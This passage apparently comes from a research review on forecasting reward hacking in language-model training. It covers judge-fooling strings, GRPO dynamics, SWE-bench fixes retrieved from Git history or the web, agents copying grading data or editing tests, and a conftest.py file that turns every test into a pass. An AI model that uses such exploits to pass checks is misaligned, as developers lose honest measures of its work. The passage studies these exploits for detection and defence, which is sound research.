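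In this experiment, the judge's acceptance rate alone predicted which loopholes were exploited almost as well as exposure did. When one exploited and one unexploited pattern are picked at random from the 24 core runs, the exploited one has the higher exposure 97% of the time and the higher acceptance rate 94% of the time. But seeding put all 14 patterns within a fairly narrow range of propensities, since the largest dose was only about 13 times the smallest. Natural propensities can differ by many powers of ten, so ignoring them would probably cause much larger errors in an ordinary run.

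The measurements also largely explain the puzzle of the two judges. Huang and colleagues' static tests grouped all symbols together, which hid a big difference between the judges on the string the policy learned. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, all three seeded policies learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge, but just one learned to exploit the original, and it was the only one that gave any pattern high enough exposure.

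### When another exploit takes over

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it can't reliably predict what happens after the first exploit has spread. In two runs against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the first exploit was "{", with onset at step 40. "Thought process:" followed at step 50 in one run and step 170 in the other, and had replaced "{" in both by step 300.

This happened because GRPO scores each answer relative to the average. Early on, this judge accepted about 21% of all answers, so both patterns scored well above average, and the brace was several times more common than "Thought process:". Once most answers were braces, the average rose towards the brace's 69% acceptance rate. A brace then earned almost no advantage, but "Thought process:", which the judge accepted on 86% of problems, still scored above average.

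Six runs had a second onset, and in each the later pattern had the higher acceptance rate. But a better exploit can take over only if the policy still samples it. In the worked example above, the unsupported theorem fooled the judge more often than the false claim of analysis, but the policy had stopped writing such theorems, so the weaker exploit remained.

Blocking the leading exploit gave little protection. In the two runs where the researchers did this, another pattern took hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the blocked one had in the original run.

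### What happened without seeding

No exploit took hold within 300 steps in the three unseeded controls, although their judge accepted the unsupported theorem on 90% of problems. This result is compatible with a true rate of exploitation as high as 63%, but the propensity measurements make a much lower rate plausible. The untouched policy wrote any of the 14 patterns about once in 9,200 answers. Even if a judge accepted every one, the policy would collect about 0.028 rewards per step. The lowest exposure that led to exploitation in the main runs was 1.92 rewards per step, about 70 times as high.

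These controls don't show that training would never find the exploits. The run by Huang and colleagues was also unseeded, but its policy wrote 8,192 answers per step, 32 times as many as in the controls. If it wrote "{" once in 9,200 answers, then at an acceptance rate of 63% it would collect about 0.56 rewards per step, and the timing formula would predict onset near step 510. The observed onset was around step 450. For the original judge, with an acceptance rate of 13%, the formula predicts onset around step 2,600, long after these runs ended.

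The close match must be partly luck, because the policy in that run was a larger model, the once-in-9,200 figure covers all 14 patterns, and the calculation extrapolates the formula well beyond the range of exposures used to fit it. Still, the calculation shows how the same loophole could go unexploited in a run of 76,800 samples and become common after 3.7 million.

The training run by Zhao and colleagues suggests another limit of the controls. It also had no seeding, yet an exploit took over within 120,000 answers, only about 1.6 times as many as in one control run. Their starting model was probably far more likely to write a bare opening phrase than the model in the controls. One small model's low propensity to write such a phrase is therefore poor evidence about another model, or even about the same model when the prompt encourages it.

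### Hidden keywords and the "rarity floor"

Prime Intellect, a company that sells tools for training models, tested the effect of propensity more directly in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). It asked a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to write a story about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded any story that contained a particular word. It repeated this with six words that differed in how often the model used them before training. Each run lasted 100 steps with 128 samples per step.

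| Word | Starting rate | Expected uses per step at the start | Steps until half the stories used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | Over 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |

"Tuesday" reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that exploits have "no rarity floor", meaning that any behaviour with a probability above zero can take over, though rare ones take longer.

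However, the rarest word in the experiment was not very rare. At its starting rate of 0.16%, "Tuesday" would appear about once every five steps, or 20 times in the whole run, even if training never made it more common. A word with a starting rate of one in a million would appear about once every 7,800 steps, and would have a 1.3% chance of appearing at all in a 100-step run.

The starting rates are also uncertain. All six match multiples of 1/640, so they may come from samples of 640 stories. If so, "Tuesday" appeared in only one story, which is compatible with a true rate between about 0.004% and 0.9%.

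For words with a starting rate above about 1%, Prime Intellect found that each doubling of that rate saved roughly three to five steps. This rule can't hold for very rare words. Going from 0.16% to one in a million takes fewer than 11 halvings, so the rule would add only about 50 steps, but the model would need thousands of steps to write the word for the first time. There is already a sign of this in the table, where "copper" was about twice as common as "Tuesday" and needed less than half as many steps.

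Any exploit with a probability above zero is possible in principle, but those below some threshold are unlikely to appear in a run of limited length. Developers can lower that threshold by using more samples, a longer run or a starting model that has already seen the behaviour, as the model in *Countdown-Code* had through accidental examples.

The keywords also spread much faster than the timing formula from the judge experiment would suggest. "Copper" started with 0.4 rewarded uses per step, well below that experiment's threshold of 1.92, but still took over within 45 steps. Several differences could explain this. Prime Intellect used a learning rate 100 times as high, and every story answered the same request, so each update applied directly to the next attempt. A word such as "copper" also fits easily into a story, while a lone brace replaces the whole answer. The threshold is therefore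 specific to the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, and other developers would have to find the threshold for their own training.

### Why easy tasks gave opposite results

Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. They compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether they used the hard problem set or an easy one, which the policy had solved five to seven times in eight. An exploit became established in seven of the hard runs and none of the easy ones. The two sets also drew on different mixes of problem collections, which could have contributed to the difference.

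Prime Intellect reports that exploits spread faster when the honest task is either very easy or nearly impossible. These runs used a writing task with up to nine checks, such as avoiding commas and writing exactly five sentences. They also included a hidden reward, this time for the word "silver".

| What the visible reward measured | Visible score during training | Steps until half the answers contained "silver" |
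|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer passed every check | Near 0 | 38 |
| The easiest check only | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Whether the answer passed any check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | 0.67, rising to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | 0.72, rising to 0.9 | 77 |

The two experiments had consistent results on very hard tasks, where an exploit may be the only way to do better than average. Their results differed on easy tasks because their reward designs treat an honest success differently.

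In the judge experiment, a correct solution and an accepted exploit earned the same reward, and an answer was either one or the other. An exploit therefore had to beat the average acceptance rate of all the answers:

average advantage of an exploit ≈ (its acceptance rate − average acceptance rate) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If the judge accepts an exploit 61% of the time, the exploit's average advantage depends on how often the judge accepts other answers. On hard problems, where the judge accepts about 21% of all answers, the advantage is about (0.61 − 0.21) ÷ 0.41, or 1.0. On easy problems, where it accepts about 64%, the advantage is (0.61 − 0.64) ÷ 0.48, or about −0.06. Training therefore makes the exploit more common on hard problems and slightly less common on easy ones. Even an exploit that always works gets only a small advantage when almost every answer is accepted, as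 *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) shows for rewarded answers in general.

In the keyword experiment, the model could do the honest task and collect the hidden reward as well:

reward = (1 − w) × visible score + w × (1 if the answer contains "silver", otherwise 0)

Here w is the weight of the hidden reward. If the task is so easy that every answer gets full marks, only "silver" distinguishes one answer from another. If one answer in a group of eight contains it, the visible score and w both cancel out of the advantage. That answer therefore gets an advantage of about 2.5, as any lone success would, however small the bonus. The same happens if the task is so hard that every answer scores zero.

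At moderate difficulty, the visible scores vary. If w is 0.2 and the visible scores, which are unrelated to the keyword, have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average advantage from including "silver" falls from 2.5 to about 1.0. Differences in honest performance account for the rest of the variation, so each update reinforces the keyword less.

This explanation depends on dividing by the standard deviation, and Prime Intellect doesn't state whether its training did so. The GRPO variant Dr. GRPO omits the division. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. Without it, the average benefit of the keyword would be the same at every difficulty, and the slower spread would need another cause. Difficulty would still matter in the judge experiment. Lyu and colleagues calculate that a rewarded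 answer would have an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.35 on easy ones without the division, compared with roughly 1.9 and 0.75 with it.

The evidence from the keyword experiment is also weaker. Prime Intellect gives one result per setting. The two moderate-difficulty settings differ by 19 steps, more than the gap between the nine-check average and either of the easy tasks, so some of the ordering could be chance. A test of different prompts gave similarly uneven results. Telling the 1B model that it could optimise for any scoring pattern made the exploit spread sooner than without that message, but the 3B model given the same message didn't learn the exploit within 100 steps.

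A forecaster should find out whether an exploit replaces honest work or adds to the reward for it. Easy tasks give some protection against a string that fools a judge, because a correct answer already earns full marks. But if the judge favours, say, flattering phrases, easy tasks give little protection, because the model can add these phrases to a correct answer and score higher.

### Gradient attacks and the KL penalty

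Gradient search like that described for image classifiers can also fool LLM judges. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) notes that such attacks produce strings with a perplexity of 10⁶ to 10⁸, and argues that a policy in training would never sample them. A string with a perplexity of 10⁶ is as unlikely under a language model as if each token had a one-in-a-million chance, so a five-token string with that perplexity would appear about once in 10³⁰ samples.

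Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the purpose as keeping the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. Training then maximises the average of

reward − β × log(probability under current policy ÷ probability under reference policy)

The reference policy is usually the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training reached the best possible policy under this objective, the odds of choosing an exploit over an honest answer would follow a formula given in *GARDO* (2025):

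final odds = starting odds × e^(reward gap ÷ β)

Suppose the exploit earns 1 and the honest answer earns 0. With β = 0.1, the penalty allows the exploit's odds to grow about 22,000-fold, so an exploit that starts at one in a million would reach only about 2%. With β = 0.01, the odds can grow by a factor of about 10⁴³, and the best policy would use the exploit almost every time, even if the exploit were the five-token string with starting odds of one in 10³⁰. In that case, the policy doesn't learn the string because it never samples it, not because of the penalty.

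The run by Zhao and colleagues used a KL penalty with β = 0.01 and still collapsed into "Thought Process:". *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested values from 0.001 to 0.1, and none stopped policies from exploiting judges that graded without reasoning first. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a different penalty prevented exploitation of a judge in mathematics tasks. This penalty steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when their weights change slightly.

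Attackers can remove these limits. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) trains an attacking policy with GRPO but sets β to zero and swaps each token for another before the text reaches the reward model. This turns the policy's ordinary samples into gibberish that it would hardly ever write itself. Although the attack uses the same algorithm as routine training, its results provide little evidence about what a policy would find without the swap.

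A failed gradient attack isn't good evidence of safety either. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tested models that score each step of a mathematical solution, using gradients to find 100 tokens that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. The average score from one small model rose from 0.24 to 0.95, but the average from a larger model from Qwen fell from 0.66 to 0.44. Yet when the researchers trained a policy with the Qwen model as its only reward, the policy found a different exploit. It wrote very little, so there were few steps to get wrong. Very short answers were probably much easier to sample than a strange sequence of 100 tokens. The training problems also came from a difficult competition, and the policies solved under 4% of them, so there were few correct solutions for training to reinforce instead of the exploit.

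*AdvJudge-Zero* searches for more realistic attacks among short strings to which the judge assigns high probability at the point where the answer belongs. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, the strings it found fooled the judge over 90% of the time. These strings are much more plausible as policy outputs than those found by gradient search, but the policy may produce them more or less often than the judge's probabilities suggest, so a forecast would require measuring how often it does.

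Routine training can also reach exploits that seem too elaborate to sample by chance. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for up to 1,200 steps against a judge that reasoned before giving a score from 0 to 9. The model learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and then add an assessment praising the refusal. GPT-4.1, acting as the judge on a creative writing benchmark, also preferred these answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The starting model would almost never have written the whole sequence. But chat models often refuse requests, and a graded score can reward each added element separately, so training may have built up the exploit in steps.

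## Known loopholes in software tasks as agents improve

The experiments with judges and keywords followed a model through a single training run. Developers also need to know whether more capable models they train later will exploit loopholes that current models don't. Software benchmarks offer some evidence, because people have run several generations of models on the same flawed tasks.

### Fixes left in the project history

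SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming agents, uses bugs that have already been fixed in public software projects. The agent gets a description of the bug and a copy of the project from before the fix, and hidden tests check its repair. The copy includes the project's history in Git, a program that records every saved change. Resetting a project to an earlier date changes the visible files but leaves later changes in the history, so in some tasks an agent could find the official fix with a command or two.

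This loophole became public in 2025. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) cites two reports from that year, one of them about Claude 4 reading later changes. SWE-bench's maintainers said then that only recent models seemed to use the loophole, in a small share of attempts, but they had no automatic way to check earlier attempts. They later removed the future history from the tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark, takes a similar precaution. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, it deletes everything after the original bug report and blocks network access.

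Some later models used the history often. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% but had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the history.

The most detailed count comes from Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool and its own model, Composer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI auditor to read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark with the same basic design. In 9% of attempts, Opus took the fix from the project history, which Cursor's copies of the tasks still contained. In 57%, it found the fix on the public web.

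### A growing gap between Claude versions

Jain then deleted the later history, blocked nearly all web access and ran several models again. These are the results on SWE-bench Multilingual, with each model at the highest effort setting tested:

| Model | Score with fixes available | Score with fixes sealed off | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
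| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |

From Opus 4.6 to 4.8, the score rose by 14.8 points with the fixes available but by only 6.0 with them blocked. The loophole barely helped Opus 4.6, but it accounted for more than half of the apparent progress by Opus 4.8. The GPT models show no such growth, so newer models don't automatically use the loophole more.

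The difference in scores also understates how often agents use a loophole. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of tasks, and it had retrieved the fix in 63% of those passes, or about 55% of all attempts. Yet blocking access to the fixes lowered its score by only 14.1 points. If the restrictions had no other effect, Opus 4.8 didn't need the fix in about three quarters of the passes where it retrieved one. Opus 4.6's tiny difference in score shows that the loophole didn't help it much, but it might likewise have looked up fixes it didn't need.

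Greater skill can lead an agent to an exploit. In one SWE-bench Multilingual task that Jain describes, an agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019, but the installed copy of the program was newer and worked correctly. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix. Similarly, an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge had to become good enough to reach the treasure room before it could use the bug there. Jain also saw more attempts to find the answer when the prompt told agents to keep working without stopping.

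### Searching after the answer has gone

Gui tested whether agents would look for a leaked fix when there was none. Nine models each made three attempts at 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. The agents could read the code and plan a repair but not edit anything. Gui removed all later history and blocked the network, then recorded three kinds of search: looking for later changes, searching Git's internal storage, and scanning the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests.

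Nearly every model searched, but some searched far more than others. MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched in nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Kimi K2.7 Code had only one recorded action, a query about installed packages that was probably reasonable for that task. Its successor, Kimi K3, had recorded searches in four of the ten.

The searches usually began after an honest attempt had stalled, but not always. The blog post *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) describes experiments by Zheng and colleagues in which some models went to the solution after barely exploring the code.

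Claude Opus 4.8 hardly searched at all in Gui's tests. If it had searched the history in 9% of attempts, as in Cursor's audit, the chance of seeing no such search in 60 attempts would be only about 1 in 300, assuming the attempts were independent. Gui's counting method may explain part of the difference. Programmers routinely list the full history, so Gui treated doing so as honest work. An agent that looked once, found nothing and moved on would not appear in the results, while in Cursor's tests the same look could have revealed the fix. But Opus also made no recorded attempt to reach the web, while other models tried despite the block. Differences in the two studies' instructions, tools and tasks could also have contributed.

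Gui argues that the models learned to search because their training environments leaked answers. That is plausible, but Gui tested only finished models and had no earlier versions for comparison. Programmers often check whether someone has already fixed a bug, so the models could also have learned the habit from human examples.

### The same leak during training

*Maco-RL* reports the exploit in training as well as in evaluation, which supplies part of the missing evidence. In one SWE-bench task, the model used Git to retrieve the official fix to Django, a web framework, and applied it. In another benchmark, it recovered the required code from a second copy of the project in a neighbouring folder instead of writing it.

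The figures given at the start, 12.33% of all attempts and 42.84% of rewarded ones, also reveal how well copying paid. Attempts that copied code earned a reward about 5.3 times as often as attempts that didn't:

(42.84 ÷ 12.33) ÷ (57.16 ÷ 87.67) ≈ 5.3

Honest success was rare on these tasks. A related Qwen model tried each of 3,122 tasks eight times and failed every attempt on 82% of them. Such difficulty favours copying, just as hard problems favoured exploits in the experiments with planted loopholes. But the researchers don't report how the rate of copying changed over the run, so the 12.33% rate could reflect the starting policy, reinforcement during the run, or both.

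They closed the leaks by deleting the history that contained fixes, the build folders, the installed copies of the projects and the duplicate source folders. They also isolated the test files and restored the originals before grading, so the agent couldn't affect the result by changing them. This removes the reward for copying, but Gui's results suggest a model could keep searching afterwards. A failed search takes only a few commands, so training may do little to discourage it.

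### Shortcuts in everyday tool use

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured exploits in tasks that agents could also complete honestly. The four families of task are processing data, investigating logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing records from several files. Each has six steps, and the instructions don't mention cheating or monitoring. In one log task, the honest route took about eight tool calls, but OpenAI's o3 found a folder of grading data and copied the answers in two calls.

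Among 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. General ability doesn't explain this range. Opus 4.5 and o3 completed similar shares of tasks (88.5% and 87.9%), but o3's exploit rate was 11.8%.

DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but an exploit rate of 0.6%. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, whereas V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples. This is good evidence that something after pretraining caused the difference, which appeared in all four task families.

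The comparison between V3 and R1-Zero can't show that reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate. The base model might already have used exploits often, in which case V3's training on examples could have suppressed them. Thaman didn't test the base model, and calls the comparison observational. It also doesn't show whether R1-Zero's training contained such loopholes. V3's rates within single families, 0.4% to 0.8%, are hard to interpret because the paper describes ten instances of six steps per family, and a single exploit in 60 steps would be 1.7%. This discrepancy is much too small to explain the gap of 13.3 percentage points between the models.

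Thaman then made the tasks harder without adding new ways to cheat. The typical honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. It reached 19.6% for o3, 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.2% for Opus 4.5, though the increases for the last two were too small to be individually significant. A model that never cheats on one set of tasks may therefore cheat on harder ones. Closing off the grading data and checking each step more strictly cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in the share of tasks completed.

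### A second measurement, with unfair tests

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder that also held the tests and most of the expected answers. Agents could write those answers into their programs or edit the tests. Nine problems were ambiguous, meaning the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions. One asked for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but its tests accepted only one arbitrary pair.

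| Agent | Exploits on 145 clear problems | Exploits on 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7% | 22.2% |

All three agents exploited the ambiguous problems far more often than the clear ones, but there were only nine ambiguous problems, so the order of the agents in the last column could easily be due to chance. The table's figures also depend on what counts as an exploit. Claude Code gave partial solutions to another 20.7% of the clear problems, for instance by solving small cases properly and printing 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues classed these as undesirable but not as reward hacking.

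A wider comparison of models showed no overall trend in exploits over time, but exploits became less common among newer and more capable Anthropic reasoning models. The researchers note that, because the problems stayed the same, exploits may have moved to harder tasks. The increases on Thaman's harder tasks make that a serious possibility.

### An exploit that passes nearly every test

An audit can show that a benchmark has no real protection even if few agents exploit the weakness. Wang, Li and colleagues wrote a nine-line file, conftest.py, that lets an agent pass nearly every SWE-bench task without fixing anything. Pytest, which runs many of the tests, loads any file with that name automatically, and this one changes every test result to a pass. SWE-bench restores the original versions of its known test files before grading but leaves new files in place.

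BenchJack is an AI auditor that looks for common flaws in benchmarks and then tries to get the highest score without doing the tasks. It found working exploits for all ten benchmarks it was tested on, with near-perfect scores on nine. Because BenchJack deliberately searches for exploits, its results show that agents could exploit these benchmarks but not how often they normally do.

EvilGenie measured how often ordinary agents used a similar exploit. All three agents could edit the tests, which would have defeated the visible checks on every problem. On the clear problems, they edited the tests before testing in one of 435 attempts, or about 0.2%. The benchmarks differ, so this isn't an estimate for the nine-line file, but it shows that agents may rarely use an exploit that would work on every problem. By contrast, Opus 4.8 looked up fixes in more than half of its attempts on SWE-bench Pro.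 Programmers normally look things up, but they have almost no honest use for a file that falsifies test results.

Tampering isn't always rare, however. Wang, Li and colleagues cite a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked the reward in over 30% of evaluation runs. The models' methods included replacing parts of the grading code while it was running.

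### The newest models on screened tasks

In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) compared deliberate attempts to cheat with ordinary attempts on the same engineering tasks. While reviewing the tasks, they told agents to maximise their scores without doing the intended work, sometimes with access to the grading code. They then ran 14 recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, eight times on each of the 26 accepted tasks. Penalties for deliberate cheating changed the scores of eight of these 2,912 attempts, or 0.3%.

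The true rate of attempted cheating was higher, because some attempts that involved cheating had already scored zero. The tasks had passed a review for exploits, and the grader ran separately from the agent's workspace. The result suggests that recent models rarely succeed at cheating once developers have looked for loopholes and closed them, but it doesn't show how often the same models would use an obvious loophole.

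*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports no significant reward hacking in its evaluation runs, but it has the same limitation because the developers had first removed the leaked history from the tasks. Isolation can also fail. METR's August 2026 report on OpenAI agents describes a case where agents broke out of the limits of an evaluation.

### From evaluation rates to training

Several training histories could produce the same exploit rate in a finished model. A model may look up fixes because training rewarded it for doing so, because human programmers do it, or because the prompt demands success. If the rate is low, the model may never have encountered the loophole, or it may have exploited it for weeks before developers patched the environment and trained the habit away. Later models may also have read about the SWE-bench exploit in pretraining, since public reports described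 it in 2025. In the UK institute's experiments, documents about exploits were enough for Olmo models to learn the exploits during reinforcement learning, but not for GPT-OSS.

Evaluation also doesn't reinforce what the agent does, so an agent that copies a fix in 9% of test attempts is as likely to copy one after the test as before it. If developers trained that agent on similar tasks with the history still in place, 256 attempts would include about 23 copied fixes that training could reinforce. The evaluation rate is therefore better evidence about the next training run than about the one that produced the model, provided the tasks and instructions are similar.

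Pooling exploit rates from different tasks hides how much they vary by task. In EvilGenie, Codex used an exploit in one of 145 clear problems and four of nine ambiguous ones, or 3.2% overall. With equal numbers of clear and ambiguous problems, the overall rate would have been about 23%. *EvalSafetyGap* treats METR's cases as examples from particular tasks and setups, not as estimates of prevalence. The exploit rates for o3 support this caution, since they were more than 30% in METR's tests and 11.8% in Thaman's.

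Studies also count different things. Jain counted retrieved fixes, Gui counted searches that could not succeed, and Cole and colleagues penalised only deliberate cheating that affected the graded work. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) separates reward hacking from other unearned passes. In one case, an agent passed after putting its tests in the wrong file. This exposed a weakness in the grader, but there was too little evidence that the agent had exploited it deliberately. Comparisons between models are much more reliable when the tasks, instructions, tools and definition of an exploit stay the same.

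## Estimating before a run whether an exploit will be found

Exploit rates in finished models are weak evidence about a run with a different model or different tasks. Before starting a run, a developer can get more direct evidence from the starting policy, the grader and, if there is enough compute, a few small runs.

### What a clean set of runs supports

The most direct test is to train several times and count the runs in which an exploit takes hold. If that happens in a share r of all runs, n independent runs will all escape it with probability (1 − r)^n. The usual 95% bound is the value of r that would produce n clean runs only 5% of the time:

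highest compatible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent runs without the exploit | Highest rate compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three clean runs are therefore compatible with an exploit that takes hold in more than half of runs. The bound is an upper limit, not a best guess, and other evidence, such as a very low propensity, can make a much lower rate plausible. But few developers can carry out the 59 runs needed to rule out a rate above 5% from clean runs alone.

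Adding episodes to a set of runs measures those runs more precisely, but it gives little evidence about whether another run would go the same way. The episodes in a run come from one evolving policy, so an early lucky sample can affect all the later ones. Three runs of 76,800 episodes contain 230,400 in total, and if those were independent, finding no exploit would put its rate below about 1 in 77,000 episodes. But if an exploit takes hold in half of all runs, there is a one in eight chance that it takes hold in none of the three, however many episodes each contains.

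Runs that share a starting policy can also depend on each other. Lyu and colleagues checked their results by also counting each starting policy once, which reduced 18 runs with exploitation to nine cases.

### Sampling the starting policy

Sampling takes much less compute than training, and separate samples from a fixed policy are closer to independent. The same formula applies, with samples in place of runs. If a pattern never appears in the 4,000 answers that Lyu and colleagues drew from each starting policy, its propensity is below 0.075% at 95% confidence. At 256 samples per step, the policy would then produce fewer than 0.19 rewarded exploits per step on average, even if the judge accepted every one. The lowest exposure that led to exploitation in the main runs was ten times higher, and a pattern with that exposure would have appeared about 30 times in the 4,000 answers.

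The sample was therefore large enough for those runs, but a developer planning a bigger run might need more samples. With 8,192 answers per step, as in the run by Huang and colleagues, a propensity of 0.075% could yield six rewarded exploits per step.

The choice of prompts matters too. The 4,000 answers were 16 attempts at each of 250 problems. If an exploit appears on only 1% of problems, there is an 8% chance that the 250 include none of those problems, and in that case more attempts at the same problems wouldn't reveal it. For a fixed number of samples, it is usually better to use more problems and fewer attempts at each.

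### Exploits nobody has listed

These bounds apply to an exploit that someone knows to look for. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, covers types that haven't appeared yet. It uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once:

probability that the next sample is of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ number of samples

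The share of samples whose type appears only once estimates how often a fresh sample will be of a new type. This works because, if we remove each sample in turn and compare it with the rest, only those samples would look new.

Suppose three types of exploit each appear exactly once in 4,000 samples. The chance that a new sample contains an unseen type is then about 3/4,000, or 0.075%. This equals the bound above, but it is an estimate for all unseen types together, while the bound is an upper limit for a single type. If the policy doesn't change, a run of 76,800 samples would contain about 58 exploits of types the developer hasn't seen. Because this estimate is based on a count of only three, its rough 95% range is wide, from 12 to 168.

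Those 58 might belong to one type or to many. If they were spread over 20 types, each type would have about three samples, far too few for an exploit to take hold in the judge experiments. The estimate also depends on how finely exploits are divided into types, because splitting a type can create more types that appear only once. And someone has to recognise an exploit of an unlisted type, for example by running a stricter grader on the same answers and reading those on which the two graders disagree.

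In EleutherAI's data from a fine-tuning experiment, about 10,000 attempts by GPT-OSS 20B at the first checkpoint (saved copy of the model) contained two exploits, each of a different kind. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that another attempt would use an unseen kind is therefore about 0.02%. The model later used other kinds, including four that direct sampling first detected at the checkpoint labelled 25 or later. But training had changed the policy by then, and nobody could have used the estimate to identify those kinds or predict when they would appear.

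### Importance sampling for very rare exploits

If an exploit appears once in a billion answers, counting is hopeless. Importance sampling takes answers from another source that produces the exploit more often, then corrects for the difference:

estimated rate = average of (1 for an exploit, otherwise 0) × (probability under the policy ÷ probability under the other source)

Suppose the other source begins one answer in ten with a certain sentence, and the policy does so in one answer in a million. An exploit that follows that sentence then counts as 1/100,000 of an exploit. The estimate is correct on average if the other source can produce everything the policy can, but with few samples it can be far too low if the source rarely follows the policy's most common route to the exploit.

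EleutherAI tested the method in 2026 on the coding problems with flawed checkers described earlier. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on some kinds of exploit and measured how often it used others. They also fine-tuned a second copy, the donor, on exploitative programs without the reasoning. When the donor reasoned before answering, its reasoning often led to an exploit. The researchers gave the first words of that reasoning to the first copy and let it finish. They assumed a model usually reasons about an exploit before writing it.

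The donor's openings were fairly natural. The main model gave a typical five-word opening a probability of about one in 7 million, compared with one in 3 trillion for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates were still poor:

| Checkpoint | Estimate from importance sampling | Rate from direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
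| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The early estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low, and they fell a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the true rate was rising. A later estimate was above 100%, an impossible probability that can arise when a few samples get very large weights. The first estimate implies that a run of 76,800 samples would almost certainly contain no exploit, whereas the measured rate implies about 22.

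The main reason seems to be that early exploits looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 exploits had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. The model was reasoning about the problem normally and happened to write a program that fooled the checker. By checkpoint 44, only 17% of exploits lacked such words. The donor's openings pointed towards deliberate exploits, so they missed the way most early exploits arose.

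The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The researchers fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict which kinds of exploit would later exceed a 10% rate. With the longer of two cutoffs, the six that exceeded 10% all had steeper slopes than the ten that didn't. But eight of those ten came from control models trained on unrelated data, so the test mostly separated a model trained to exploit from models that weren't. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning on examples, not reinforcement learning, in which the model would have had to find the exploits itself.

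Importance sampling has worked better for harmful answers to fixed requests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made a model less safe by adding a vector to its internal activations, then sampled from the altered model and reweighted the answers. This matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison used 10,000 direct samples per request, so it can't confirm the method's much smaller estimates, some below one in a billion.

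The same study found that ordinary rewording changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, which is a strong reason not to rely on one prompt. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. If exploits are similarly sensitive to wording, a propensity measured with slightly different instructions from those used in training could be badly wrong.

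### Extrapolating to more prompts

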